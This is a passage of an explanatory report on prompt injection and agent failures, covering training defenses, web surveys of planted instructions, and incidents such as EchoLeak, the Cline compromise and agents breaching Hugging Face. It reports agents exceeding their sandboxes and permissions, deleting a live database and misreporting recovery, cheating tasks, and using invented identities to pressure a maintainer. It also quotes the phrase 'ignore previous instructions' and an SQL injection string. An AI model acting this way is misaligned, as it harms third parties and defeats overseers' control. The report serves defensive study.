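He and colleagues think the larger collection did worse at least partly because it repeated a few techniques. An attack program that finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, earns rewards by using it again. Both programs have features that encourage variety, but these measure differences in wording, so RL-Hammer could satisfy its variety measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

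To check this, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each attack and condensed the descriptions into a list. Another model then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate source. For attacks on Qwen, the score for RL-Hammer's list leveled off at about 0.2, and the score for PISmith's list stopped improving early. This is good evidence that both collections were narrow, but weaker evidence that narrowness caused the difference between them, since RL-Hammer's was narrow too.

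PIPETTE, the researchers' own system, gives the attack program an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a technique not yet on the list. Its list reached about 0.6. Attackers who could revise their text hijacked PIPETTE's agents in at most 10 percent of the 40 tasks on the three models tested this way. But PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so this result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the varied attacks and how much from that general rule.

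### More situations or better principles

Li and colleagues wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the second. Models trained on either longer spec misbehaved less than those trained on the rules alone.

The explanations did more than the subrules to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. For the older Qwen model, the rate of such reasoning fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules. For the newer one, it fell from 6 percent to zero with explanations and to 2 percent with subrules.

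Enough examples can sometimes make up for the missing explanations. When Li and colleagues increased the number of chats with written reasoning to up to 80,000, Qwen3-32B's misbehavior fell almost to zero without any midtraining. With midtraining, the model needed about a tenth as many chats for similar results. But these chats contained reasons as well as correct answers, and differences are hard to detect when scores are close to zero.

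The best evidence for teaching principles is that rewriting the training answers to the same ethical dilemmas cut Claude's misbehavior from 19 to 1 percent. The best evidence for broad coverage is that adding tools and system prompts to unchanged requests improved results, and that ReDiR did worse against a new kind of attacker. The number of examples matters less than how they differ. For example, PISmith's attacks came from twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer's but may have taught few techniques, while Anthropic's advice chats covered many moral problems even though they included no agents.

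Teaching a model a principle also requires examples of when the principle doesn't apply. The Google DeepMind team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each training example looked reasonable, but the model learned to ask all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" An agent with that habit would constantly interrupt its user.

A principle can't help if the agent doesn't recognize that it applies. In the shopping attack by Choi and colleagues, a fake "Read More" button led the agent to buy a product. An agent that had firmly learned never to spend money without permission could still have clicked it, because nothing it had read indicated that the click would make a purchase. Training on forged page elements might help with that mistake, while ethical advice would not.

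## Incidents and measurements from deployed agents

Evidence about deployed agents is less complete than evidence from experiments, where researchers decide what an agent reads and count how often it fails. Researchers have counted hostile text on the public web that agents might read, and users and companies have reported individual failures, but very few records link such text to a failure.

### Hostile text on the public web

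Google searched several snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, for text meant to influence AI systems. Software first selected pages with phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of these pages were harmless, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection, so Google then used Gemini to identify the real attempts, and people checked the results.

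Most of the real attempts were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, self-promotion or efforts to keep AI systems away. Text on one site was meant to send agents to a page that never finishes loading. A few attempts were meant to steal data, and others contained commands to delete the reader's files, though Google considered these commands unlikely to work. Google found little use of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

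The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the underlying counts, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 texts to 33 could easily be chance, but one from 2,500 to 3,300 almost certainly couldn't, unless one site owner had copied the same text onto hundreds of pages.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot for 3,963 phrases and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. The pages came from only 285 of almost 25 million hosts. Site operators wrote 81 percent of the instructions, while fewer than 2 percent came from visitors, for instance in comments.

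Two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. The table shows what the instructions seemed to be for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Restricting the use of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
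| Replacing the system's task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Stealing data | 13 |

Much of this text is defensive, and attempts at theft are extremely rare. But 157 of the disruptive instructions contained commands that could do serious damage if an agent ran them, such as one to delete a database.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow such text, in 5,200 trials with 13 models that summarized web pages. Smaller models followed the planted instructions up to 8 percent of the time when they received the page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rates were 0.2 to 1.1 percent. The trials didn't measure how often an agent with a command line would run a destructive command.

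Both searches relied on known phrases, so they probably missed subtler attacks like Johann Rehberger's page, which put an obstacle in the agent's way without ordering it to do anything harmful. The same limitation affects another finding by Khodayari and colleagues, that 99 percent of the instructions were direct attempts to override the model's task, because many of their search phrases were variations on "ignore previous instructions". Common Crawl also leaves out private email, company documents and most social media.

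### Attempts at payment fraud

Security companies have found text planted to get money through AI agents. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten examples that the security firm Forcepoint found on live websites. One contained step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000 through PayPal, and another directed agents to a donation page. The rest included a request for a poem about corn and attempts to obtain a secret key, delete files and redirect visitors.

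Sewani concludes that a real-world action follows in every case, but he doesn't identify any agent that obeyed. He may also overstate the threat in some of his labels. He classifies one text as an attempt to steal a key, but it also contains an instruction not to reveal "the flag", a term for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so it could come from such a puzzle.

Sewani thinks similar wording on several sites suggests organized tools. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports this view but notes that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of the instructions in their data, many of them defensive. Unrelated site owners therefore seem to copy from one another often, which also weakens Sewani's inference.

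The security company Zscaler found two campaigns with a clearer commercial aim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One used a page disguised as documentation for a Python library, with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 license key, supposedly needed to fix an error, and steps for paying in cryptocurrency. The site also tried to cheat human developers. The other campaign imitated a cryptocurrency service and included instructions for agents to rank the fake site first.

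Zscaler ran its own agent on these sites with 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. The test shows that the text could work on some current models, but not whether anyone outside Zscaler lost money.

### Hostile content in working products

In June 2025, the security company Aim disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can search a company's email and documents to answer an employee's questions. An attacker could email the employee instructions for Copilot that were worded as if for a human reader, which helped the email get past Microsoft's injection filter. When the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email together with private material and send some of that material to the attacker, without the employee clicking on anything.

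EchoLeak shows that an attack could succeed against a widely used product with its defenses on. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

In February 2026, an attack affected users of Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers used another AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in a report's title could redirect the sorting agent and eventually expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Days later, an intruder with stolen credentials published a version that also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Khan believes someone found his test and used the same method.

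The people harmed by the hijacked sorting agent had never used it. The number of downloads measures the damage after one successful intrusion. To estimate the attack success rate, a developer would also need to know how many hostile bug reports the agent read without obeying them.

### Failures without an attacker

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told him, incorrectly, that he couldn't restore the data.

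When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked" after database queries returned nothing. An empty result is ordinary tool output, and it could plausibly have led the agent to treat the database as broken. But the agent gave this account afterward, so it is weak evidence of the cause. Replit responded by separating the databases agents use for development from the live ones, which limits the damage from a mistaken deletion whatever its cause.

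The rejected-code incident mentioned earlier also began with ordinary content. In February 2026, an agent running on OpenClaw under the name MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project wanted a human contributor for that task. The agent researched his past work, published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity, and later apologized.

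Shambaugh's reply contained no instruction to attack him, and it may not have been the only cause of the attack. The agent's anonymous operator later denied ordering the post and released the file that defined the agent's personality. The file contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. As in the sabotage scenario of Lynch and colleagues, the agent faced an obstacle while in a role that encouraged resistance, and it is unclear how much the role contributed. The matplotlib case also depends on the operator's account, which nobody has fully verified.

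### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into real systems. These agents were not customer products and had weaker safeguards than such products do, but they acted on real networks. In both cases, the environment differed from what the agents or their developers assumed.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that had to break into test software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI believed it had isolated the agents from the internet and from one another, but they could install software through an internal service that had internet access. They exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet, and also used the service to post messages to one another.

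The agents then gained control of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained credentials and limited private data. They also accessed an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they accessed an account on another, unnamed service as well. Afterward, agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

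The agents also had a false belief about their environment. Many had already found the correct answers by cheating, but they read the published scoring code online and concluded that an answer would count only if they had used the intended method. OpenAI's own version of the code didn't check the method, so further work couldn't improve their scores. In many cases, this false belief led agents to keep attacking Hugging Face for days.

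Impossible tasks also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and those tasks made up 93 percent of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. This fits Jiang and Tang's experiments on obstacles, in which agents broke rules when they had no permitted way to succeed.

Messages from other agents also changed what individual agents did. One agent recognized that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorized and paused. Another wrote "GO" on the board and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Other agents read the same board and refused to take part, so the same text didn't affect every run the same way.

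OpenAI later tested how often its models tried to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt. This is strong evidence that the setup mattered, though it comes from OpenAI's own test on one set of tasks. It also means the failure rate from the July tests doesn't apply to ordinary ChatGPT users.

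### Anthropic's agents and the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The agents did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests. The prompts also set no limits on where the agents could look for the hidden answer.

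Material inside the tests then pointed the agents toward real targets. In one test, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. In another, a fictional setup guide named a software package that didn't exist, and the agent published a malicious package under that name on a public registry. In a third test, the agent couldn't reach its intended target and scanned about 9,000 others.

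| Model | Runs | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of live data | Continued, even after recognizing that the system was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | 15 systems that ran its package, and more systems at a security company | Decided that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | One company's web application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

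Mythos 5 initially reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if it was on the real internet. It then wrongly dismissed that possibility, partly because the computers' clocks correctly showed the year 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but also judged that Mythos 5 had gone too far regardless of what it believed.

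The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against reading much into that because the three models faced different tests. The false prompt is a weaker excuse for Opus 4.7's behavior, because the model eventually recognized in all four of its runs that the target was real. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

### A case with a count of runs

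The *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is one of the few incident reports that include a clear count of runs. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking task in 122 runs. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
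|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **122** | **10 (8%)** | **19** |

In the most serious sequence, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented identities to pressure a volunteer, who rejected the code. Agents also planted instructions for other AI coding systems to find, so agents can write hostile content as well as read it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered the Mythos sequence its clearest example of an agent engaging in sustained, potentially deceptive behavior toward a real person without specific instructions to do so.

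AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the agents didn't break out of their isolated computers. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't succeed within the rules. That mistake can't explain every case, because some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

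Although the number of runs is known, 8 percent is not a general failure rate, because all the runs used the same difficult task and unusually permissive settings. The runs were also not independent, since one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort. AISI therefore says it can't yet estimate how likely such behavior is elsewhere.

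Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found six that reached the three organizations, or about one in 23,500. That rate is roughly 1,900 times lower than AISI's, but the two rates measure different things. AISI gave every agent internet access and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Anthropic counted runs that gained unauthorized access to real systems. Anthropic's total also includes runs in which the agent may never have had a working connection. Without knowing how many runs had one, nobody can calculate how often its agents attacked real systems when they had the chance.

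### The missing denominator

Most incident reports have no such count at all. A simple equation shows what the number of reports depends on:

reported failures = exposures × failure rate × share of failures reported

An *exposure* is an occasion on which the agent could have failed in the way being studied, such as reading a planted instruction or finding an empty database. Suppose one failure in ten becomes public. Twenty reports would then imply 200 failures, which could come from 20,000 exposures with a failure rate of 1 percent or from 2 million exposures with a rate of 0.01 percent. The agent in the first case is a hundred times more likely to fail per exposure, but the number of public reports is the same.

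Trends in incident reports are just as ambiguous. If people use agents four times as much and the failure rate halves, reports double even though each run is safer. Searches of the web for hostile text, such as Google's, help estimate how much of it exists, but not how often agents read it. Laboratory tests estimate how often particular models fail after reading particular attacks. Multiplying the two estimates would be misleading, because the attacks that researchers test are mostly much better than those found on the web.

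The share of failures that people report is hard to estimate because some victims don't know that anything happened. When Anthropic contacted the organizations its models had broken into, the two it could reach had not detected the activity. Anthropic found the intrusions only because OpenAI's disclosure led it to search old test records. The earliest intrusion dated from April, three months before.

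Developers can also overlook a failure they have partly seen. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the board again, and they decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but the system wasn't running on those tests.

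The company involved often decides how much outsiders can examine. OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study its agents' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that their task covered only July 7 to 13. That period excluded the first messages in May and most of the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own network.

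In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that three people worked at OpenAI over a total of six days. They report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes during that week. The investigation is much stronger evidence than a company's account alone, but it can't show how often similar behavior occurred in other weeks or other tests.

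Public databases collect these cases but can't supply numbers that nobody published. For example, the AI-generated summary in the OECD AI incident monitor's entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), covers the three organizations and the misconfigured tests but omits the 141,006 runs. A researcher who counted such entries would give the same weight to Anthropic's six runs and a failure seen once in a hundred runs.

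An incident can still disprove a claim that something can't happen. EchoLeak showed that an attack through ordinary email was possible despite a filter and a major company's security review, and the July incidents showed that an agent can leave an environment its developers considered sealed. Researchers can also use detailed logs to identify possible causes, such as impossible tasks or a message that looked like permission, and then test them by changing one condition at a time.

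Estimating the failure rate requires a different kind of record. A company could review a random sample of runs for harmful actions and publish the number reviewed, even if it found none. If the sample contained no harmful actions, that would limit how high the failure rate could be, but only for the kinds of work and the period the sample covered.

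## What macros and web scripts show about documents that can act

People have used agents widely for only a few years, so there is little evidence about which defenses last. Office documents and web pages have a longer history with a similar problem. Both were originally just for reading and later gained *active content*, code that runs when someone opens the document or page. With an agent, a stranger's text can also lead to actions that use the user's access. This history is only an analogy, so its lessons need to be checked against experiments with agents.

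### Office macros

A *macro* is a small program stored in a document, usually to automate repetitive work. In the mid-1990s, Microsoft Word looked for a macro named AutoOpen whenever it opened a document, and ran it without asking. The Concept virus used this feature in 1995. Gordon, in *What a (Winword.)Concept*, explains how it spread:

1. The user opens an infected document, and Word runs its AutoOpen macro.
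2. The macro copies the virus into Word's general template, which Word uses for new documents by default.
3. One of the copied macros replaces the "Save As" command.
4. Every document the user then saves with that command carries the virus.

AgentWorm spread between OpenClaw agents in much the same way, by writing itself into a file that the software loads at the start of each session.

The Concept virus did little damage. Its "PayLoad" macro contained only the comment "That's enough to prove my point". But Gordon warned that Word had "no concept of privilege", so any document could permanently change how the program worked. Viruses had previously spread through programs, but The Christian Science Monitor's *New Kind of Virus Riles Fanfare for Windows 95* reported that now "even data files are suspect".

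The Melissa virus of March 1999 spread much faster than earlier macro viruses because it emailed itself to the first 50 entries in the victim's address book. If none of the 50 recipients was already infected, the outbreak would grow as long as more than one in 50 opened the document and let the macro run. CERT/CC (1999), a computer security center at Carnegie Mellon University, received the first confirmed reports on a Friday. By Monday, Melissa had reached more than 100,000 computers, and one site reported 32,000 copies of the message in 45 minutes. CERT/CC's advice began with "Disable macros by default."

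Word 97 warned users about macros, but the Melissa virus still spread. *Who Needs to Exploit Vulnerabilities When You Have Macros?* (Dormann, 2016) compares the warnings in successive versions of Office. The last row of the table adds a later change by Microsoft.

| Version | Warning | Main choices |
|---|---|---|
| Office 97 | Clear statement that macros can be harmful | Disable macros, enable them, or don't open the file |
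| Office 2000 to 2003 | Less informative | Open the file with macros disabled |
| Office 2007 | Vague bar, with the risks explained one click away | Keep macros disabled or enable them |
| Office 2010 and 2013 | Short bar, with the explanation behind text that doesn't look clickable | One obvious button, "Enable Content" |
| From 2022, for internet files | Security warning | Learn more, with no button to enable macros |

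Office 2010 also introduced Protected View, which lets people read a document in a restricted environment where macros can't run. Users could leave it, so attackers put text at the top of the document telling them to. In 2016, Microsoft reported that 98 percent of the Office threats it detected in businesses used macros. It gave company administrators an optional setting that blocked macros in files from the internet.

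In February 2022, Microsoft announced that five Office programs on Windows would block macros in files from the internet by default. The block relies on the *Mark of the Web*, a label that Windows attaches to those files. Someone who needs a blocked macro can remove the label by hand, and a company can approve particular folders or publishers. Customers complained, including one whose business made Excel reports for clients, and Microsoft briefly reversed the change before reinstating it.

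The security company Proofpoint reported in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macros fell by about 66 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Computer Weekly reported just under 70 campaigns using VBA, the main kind of macro, in October and just over 21 in June. But Microsoft's VBA block had reached only a preview version of Office in April, so most users didn't have it during much of this decline. Attackers may have been preparing for the change. Microsoft had also announced a block on an older kind of Excel macro in October 2021, and a few large criminal groups can shift the totals.

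The later figures are better evidence. Macros barely appeared in Proofpoint's data for early 2023, according to *Crime Finds a Way* (2023). IBM X-Force, which tracks spam separately, found a 93 percent year-over-year drop in emails carrying documents with VBA macros. Both companies measured what attackers sent, so their figures don't show how many people were harmed.

### Scripts in the browser

Browser makers faced the same problem but couldn't solve it by turning scripts off, because websites came to depend on them. In the mid-1990s, web pages gained three main kinds of active content. JavaScript ran inside the page. Java applets were small programs that ran in a sandbox, with limited access to the computer. Microsoft's ActiveX controls had the same access as ordinary Windows programs, and the browser relied mainly on digital signatures and the user's permission to keep out harmful ones.

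A signature identifies who published a program, but it doesn't limit what the program can do. Java's sandbox did set limits, although attackers repeatedly found flaws that let them escape it. Modern browsers no longer support Java applets or ActiveX, but they still run JavaScript by default on almost every site.

One reason is the *same-origin policy*, which Netscape introduced in the mid-1990s. An *origin* is the combination of a site's protocol, host name and port. A script from one origin generally can't read pages or data from another, so a script on a gossip site can't read the email a user has open in another tab. The browser enforces this whether or not the script is malicious.

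*Cross-site scripting* gets around the policy by placing the attacker's code in the trusted site's own page. Suppose a shop displays customer reviews without checking them for code. An attacker submits a review containing a script, and the shop's server sends it to every visitor as part of the page. Each visitor's browser then gives the script the shop's privileges because it came from the shop.

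Samy Kamkar used this weakness on the social network MySpace in October 2005. When a logged-in user viewed his profile, a script sent Kamkar a friend request and copied itself to the viewer's profile, along with the words "but most of all, samy is my hero". The script reached more than a million profiles within about 20 hours. MySpace tried to block scripts by removing the word "javascript", but Kamkar split the word across two lines, and some browsers still ran the code.

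Browser makers later added *content security policy*, which lets a site list the sources its pages may load scripts from. A strict policy also blocks scripts inserted directly into the page, which would have stopped a worm like Kamkar's, but many sites wrote policies too loose to protect them much. Browsers also began to run pages in separate processes with limited access to the computer. Chrome extended this to *site isolation*, which puts different sites in different processes, so an attacker who takes over one process has a harder time reaching another site's data.

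### Harmful defaults can last for decades

CERT/CC recommended disabling macros by default in 1999, and Microsoft removed the easy way to enable them in files from the internet 23 years later. Sophos' *Office macro security on again off again feature now back on again* notes that people could already turn on the protection themselves, but this was difficult for small businesses and home users. Companies that relied on macros would notice a block at once but wouldn't see the infections it prevented.

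Agent developers face similar incentives. OpenClaw's labeling of group-chat messages as the user's own was a risky default, and few of its owners seem to turn on the strongest protections. But a company that runs an agent on its own servers can change a default for all its users at once, while people kept old copies of Office for years. The incentives that delayed safer defaults for macros could also delay them for agents, though not necessarily for as long.

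### Asking the user to decide

A warning is of little use if nearly every document that triggers it is safe. Suppose an accountant opens 1,000 documents with macros in a year and two are hostile. Clicking "Enable Content" is the right choice 99.8 percent of the time, so the accountant learns to click it. Even careful users don't protect a large company for long. If 100 employees each have an independent 5 percent chance of enabling a hostile macro, the chance that at least one does is 99.4 percent.

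Dormann argues that the design of the warning matters too. He partly blames the "Enable Content" button for the return of macro viruses in the 2010s, because older versions of Office had made the safe choice easier. He didn't test this, and macros also appealed to attackers because they worked across many versions of Office. TechTarget's *Microsoft disables VBA macros by default* quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, who was more pessimistic and said that users have historically clicked through any warning.

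Requests for approval are probably a weaker defense for agents than they were for macros. An agent often makes many tool calls for each user message, so approving every call would soon become routine. The user also may not know what the agent is about to do, as in the shopping attack by Choi and colleagues.

After the 2022 change to Office, people could still override the block, but they had to do it outside the document, where attackers had no button to direct them to. Similarly, an agent's software could ask users to approve only rare, serious actions, and could show a payment's real recipient and amount instead of the model's description.

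### Source and privilege

Antivirus programs look for patterns from known malicious code, so, as CERT/CC explained, they miss a virus once it has changed enough to stop matching. Anyone could copy and alter a macro virus, and CERT/CC cites a count of more than 1,000 variants by 1998. That year CIAC, the US Department of Energy's computer security team, warned that scanners would probably miss new ones. Attackers also renamed infected Word files with the ending .RTF, because scanners skipped that file type by default.

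The macro block uses the Mark of the Web, a record of where a file came from, so it works without analyzing the macro itself. Nobody compared the block with antivirus scanning in a controlled test. But macro attacks remained common through two decades of scanning and nearly disappeared within about a year of the block, which is good evidence for setting limits based on where content comes from.

Experiments with agents support the same conclusion. Detectors that looked for hostile text failed against most adaptive attacks, while limits on an agent's tools blocked some attacks regardless of their wording. But a browser's existing limits don't automatically apply to an agent. The same-origin policy restricts scripts, not the user, and a browser agent can act across sites as the user does.

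*Building Browser Agents* (2025) describes an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hid instructions on a web page. When a user asked Comet to summarize the page, the instructions could make it fetch a one-time password from the user's email, which a script on the page couldn't have read.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026) tested seven browsers with built-in agents and found that their designs varied widely. In the least restrictive ones, a malicious site that hijacked the agent could use it to steal data from other sites. The security company Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), compares such attacks to cross-site scripting and to *cross-site request forgery*, in which one site makes the browser send a request to another where the user is logged in. It blames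 inadequate isolation, so better software around the model could prevent some of these attacks.

Google is adapting the older browser defenses to Chrome's agent through "Origin Sets", which limit the sites the agent can use for a task. An agent buying ingredients for a recipe may need the recipe site and a grocery store, but not the user's bank. A separate model also checks each proposed action against the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, this model receives only a description of the action, so text on a page has fewer ways to influence it. Related proposals include *ceLLMate* (2025), a sandbox for browser agents, and *SPIDES* (2026), which controls how information flows through them.

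The Samy worm shows that a trusted site can contain an attacker's text. A coding agent restricted to one code-hosting site still reads comments by strangers there. Content security policy lets a browser distinguish between scripts on the same page, but a model reading the page has no equally firm way to separate the owner's words from a visitor's.

A source label also has to stay with content when it is copied. Attackers avoided the Mark of the Web by putting a document inside a container file such as an ISO, which packs several files into one. Windows labeled the container but not the document extracted from it. An agent's stored notes can lose their source labels in a similar way. Software can easily copy a label from a container to its contents, but a summary is harder to label because one sentence may combine claims from ten sources.

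### Where the attackers went

As macro attacks declined, Proofpoint saw the number of campaigns using container files and Windows shortcuts rise by nearly 175 percent between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with shortcuts alone grew by 1,675 percent, though probably from a small starting number. Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default* (2023) reports that container files also declined once Microsoft closed that route. Attackers then tried hiding malicious files inside web pages. They also used files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

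Despite these shifts, the block probably made attacks harder. In the overview of *Crime Finds a Way*, Proofpoint says that attackers kept changing methods and hadn't settled on a reliable replacement for macros, and such constant testing takes time and skill. But the fall in macro attacks overstates the fall in total harm if attackers replaced some of them with other methods, and the figures don't show how many they replaced.

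Attackers who target agents may find it easier to switch, because they can often change the wording instead of the file type. Choi and colleagues' false-data attacks, for example, got past a filter designed to catch instructions. Defenders therefore need to measure harmful actions through every channel, since a lower success rate for one kind of attack could just mean attackers have moved to another.

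### Where the analogy breaks

Most people don't need macros. Dormann gives the example of an organization with 10,000 employees in which only 10 people in finance need them, so administrators can disable macros for the other 9,990. Those employees can still read their documents in full. There is no similar way to stop a document from influencing an agent that reads it, because the agent has to use what it reads to do its job.

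Protected View also separated reading from acting. An attacker had to use the document's text to persuade a person to leave Protected View before the macro could run. In an agent, the same model often reads the persuasive text and chooses the action. A developer can have a model without tools do the reading, as CaMeL does, but the agent still has to use some of what that model extracts.

Another difference is that software can separate code from data in documents and databases. SQL injection, the older attack on databases mentioned earlier, illustrates this. Suppose a website searches for a customer with the command

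SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '[what the visitor typed]'

A visitor who types ' OR '1'='1 closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, so the database returns every customer. The standard fix is a *parameterized query*, in which the website sends the command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database parses the command before filling the slot, so the text can't change what the command does, and the database searches for a customer whose name is ' OR '1'='1.

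David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the NCSC in December 2025, that language models don't separate commands from values as databases do. They only predict the next token from all the text so far. Developers can make attacks harder by marking some text as data or training the model to give it less weight. Neither method guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in that text, so he thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

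The NCSC was less pessimistic in 2023, when it suggested that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it could lead developers to wait for a fix like parameterized queries. He does see one parallel in how attacks on databases peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on SQL without protecting against injection. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches, and he fears that companies will repeat this pattern by adding language models to most of their software.

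His argument rules out copying the fix for SQL injection, but not the lessons from browsers. The same-origin policy is based on the assumption that some scripts will be hostile, so it limits what scripts can reach without having to separate good ones from bad ones. Limits on an agent's tools work the same way, because ordinary software enforces them after the model has chosen an action, whatever led to that choice.

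David C recommends this approach himself. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program with special access that outsiders can trick into using that access for them. He endorses a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. If a stranger can't read the company's files, an agent reading an email from the stranger shouldn't be able to either. Blocked tool calls can also alert the company to an attack, since attackers usually need several tries.

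Applying the rule strictly would prevent much useful work. An agent can't answer a stranger's request for a meeting without checking the user's calendar, which the stranger has no right to see. The developer could let the agent see only which hours are free, but somebody has to design that exception. Meta's Rule of Two leads to similar compromises. The problem was easier to solve in browsers because most sites can work without reading one another's data, while users often want an agent because it can combine information from several places.

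Privilege limits also reduce the harm an agent can do by misreading ordinary content, a problem that the history of macros barely covers because a macro virus needs an author. A label showing that the content came from a trusted source wouldn't prevent the mistake, but denying the agent permission to delete live data would limit the damage. Replit's change after the Lemkin incident follows the same principle. These limits can't stop an agent from making a bad recommendation or putting a false figure in a report, because neither requires special access.
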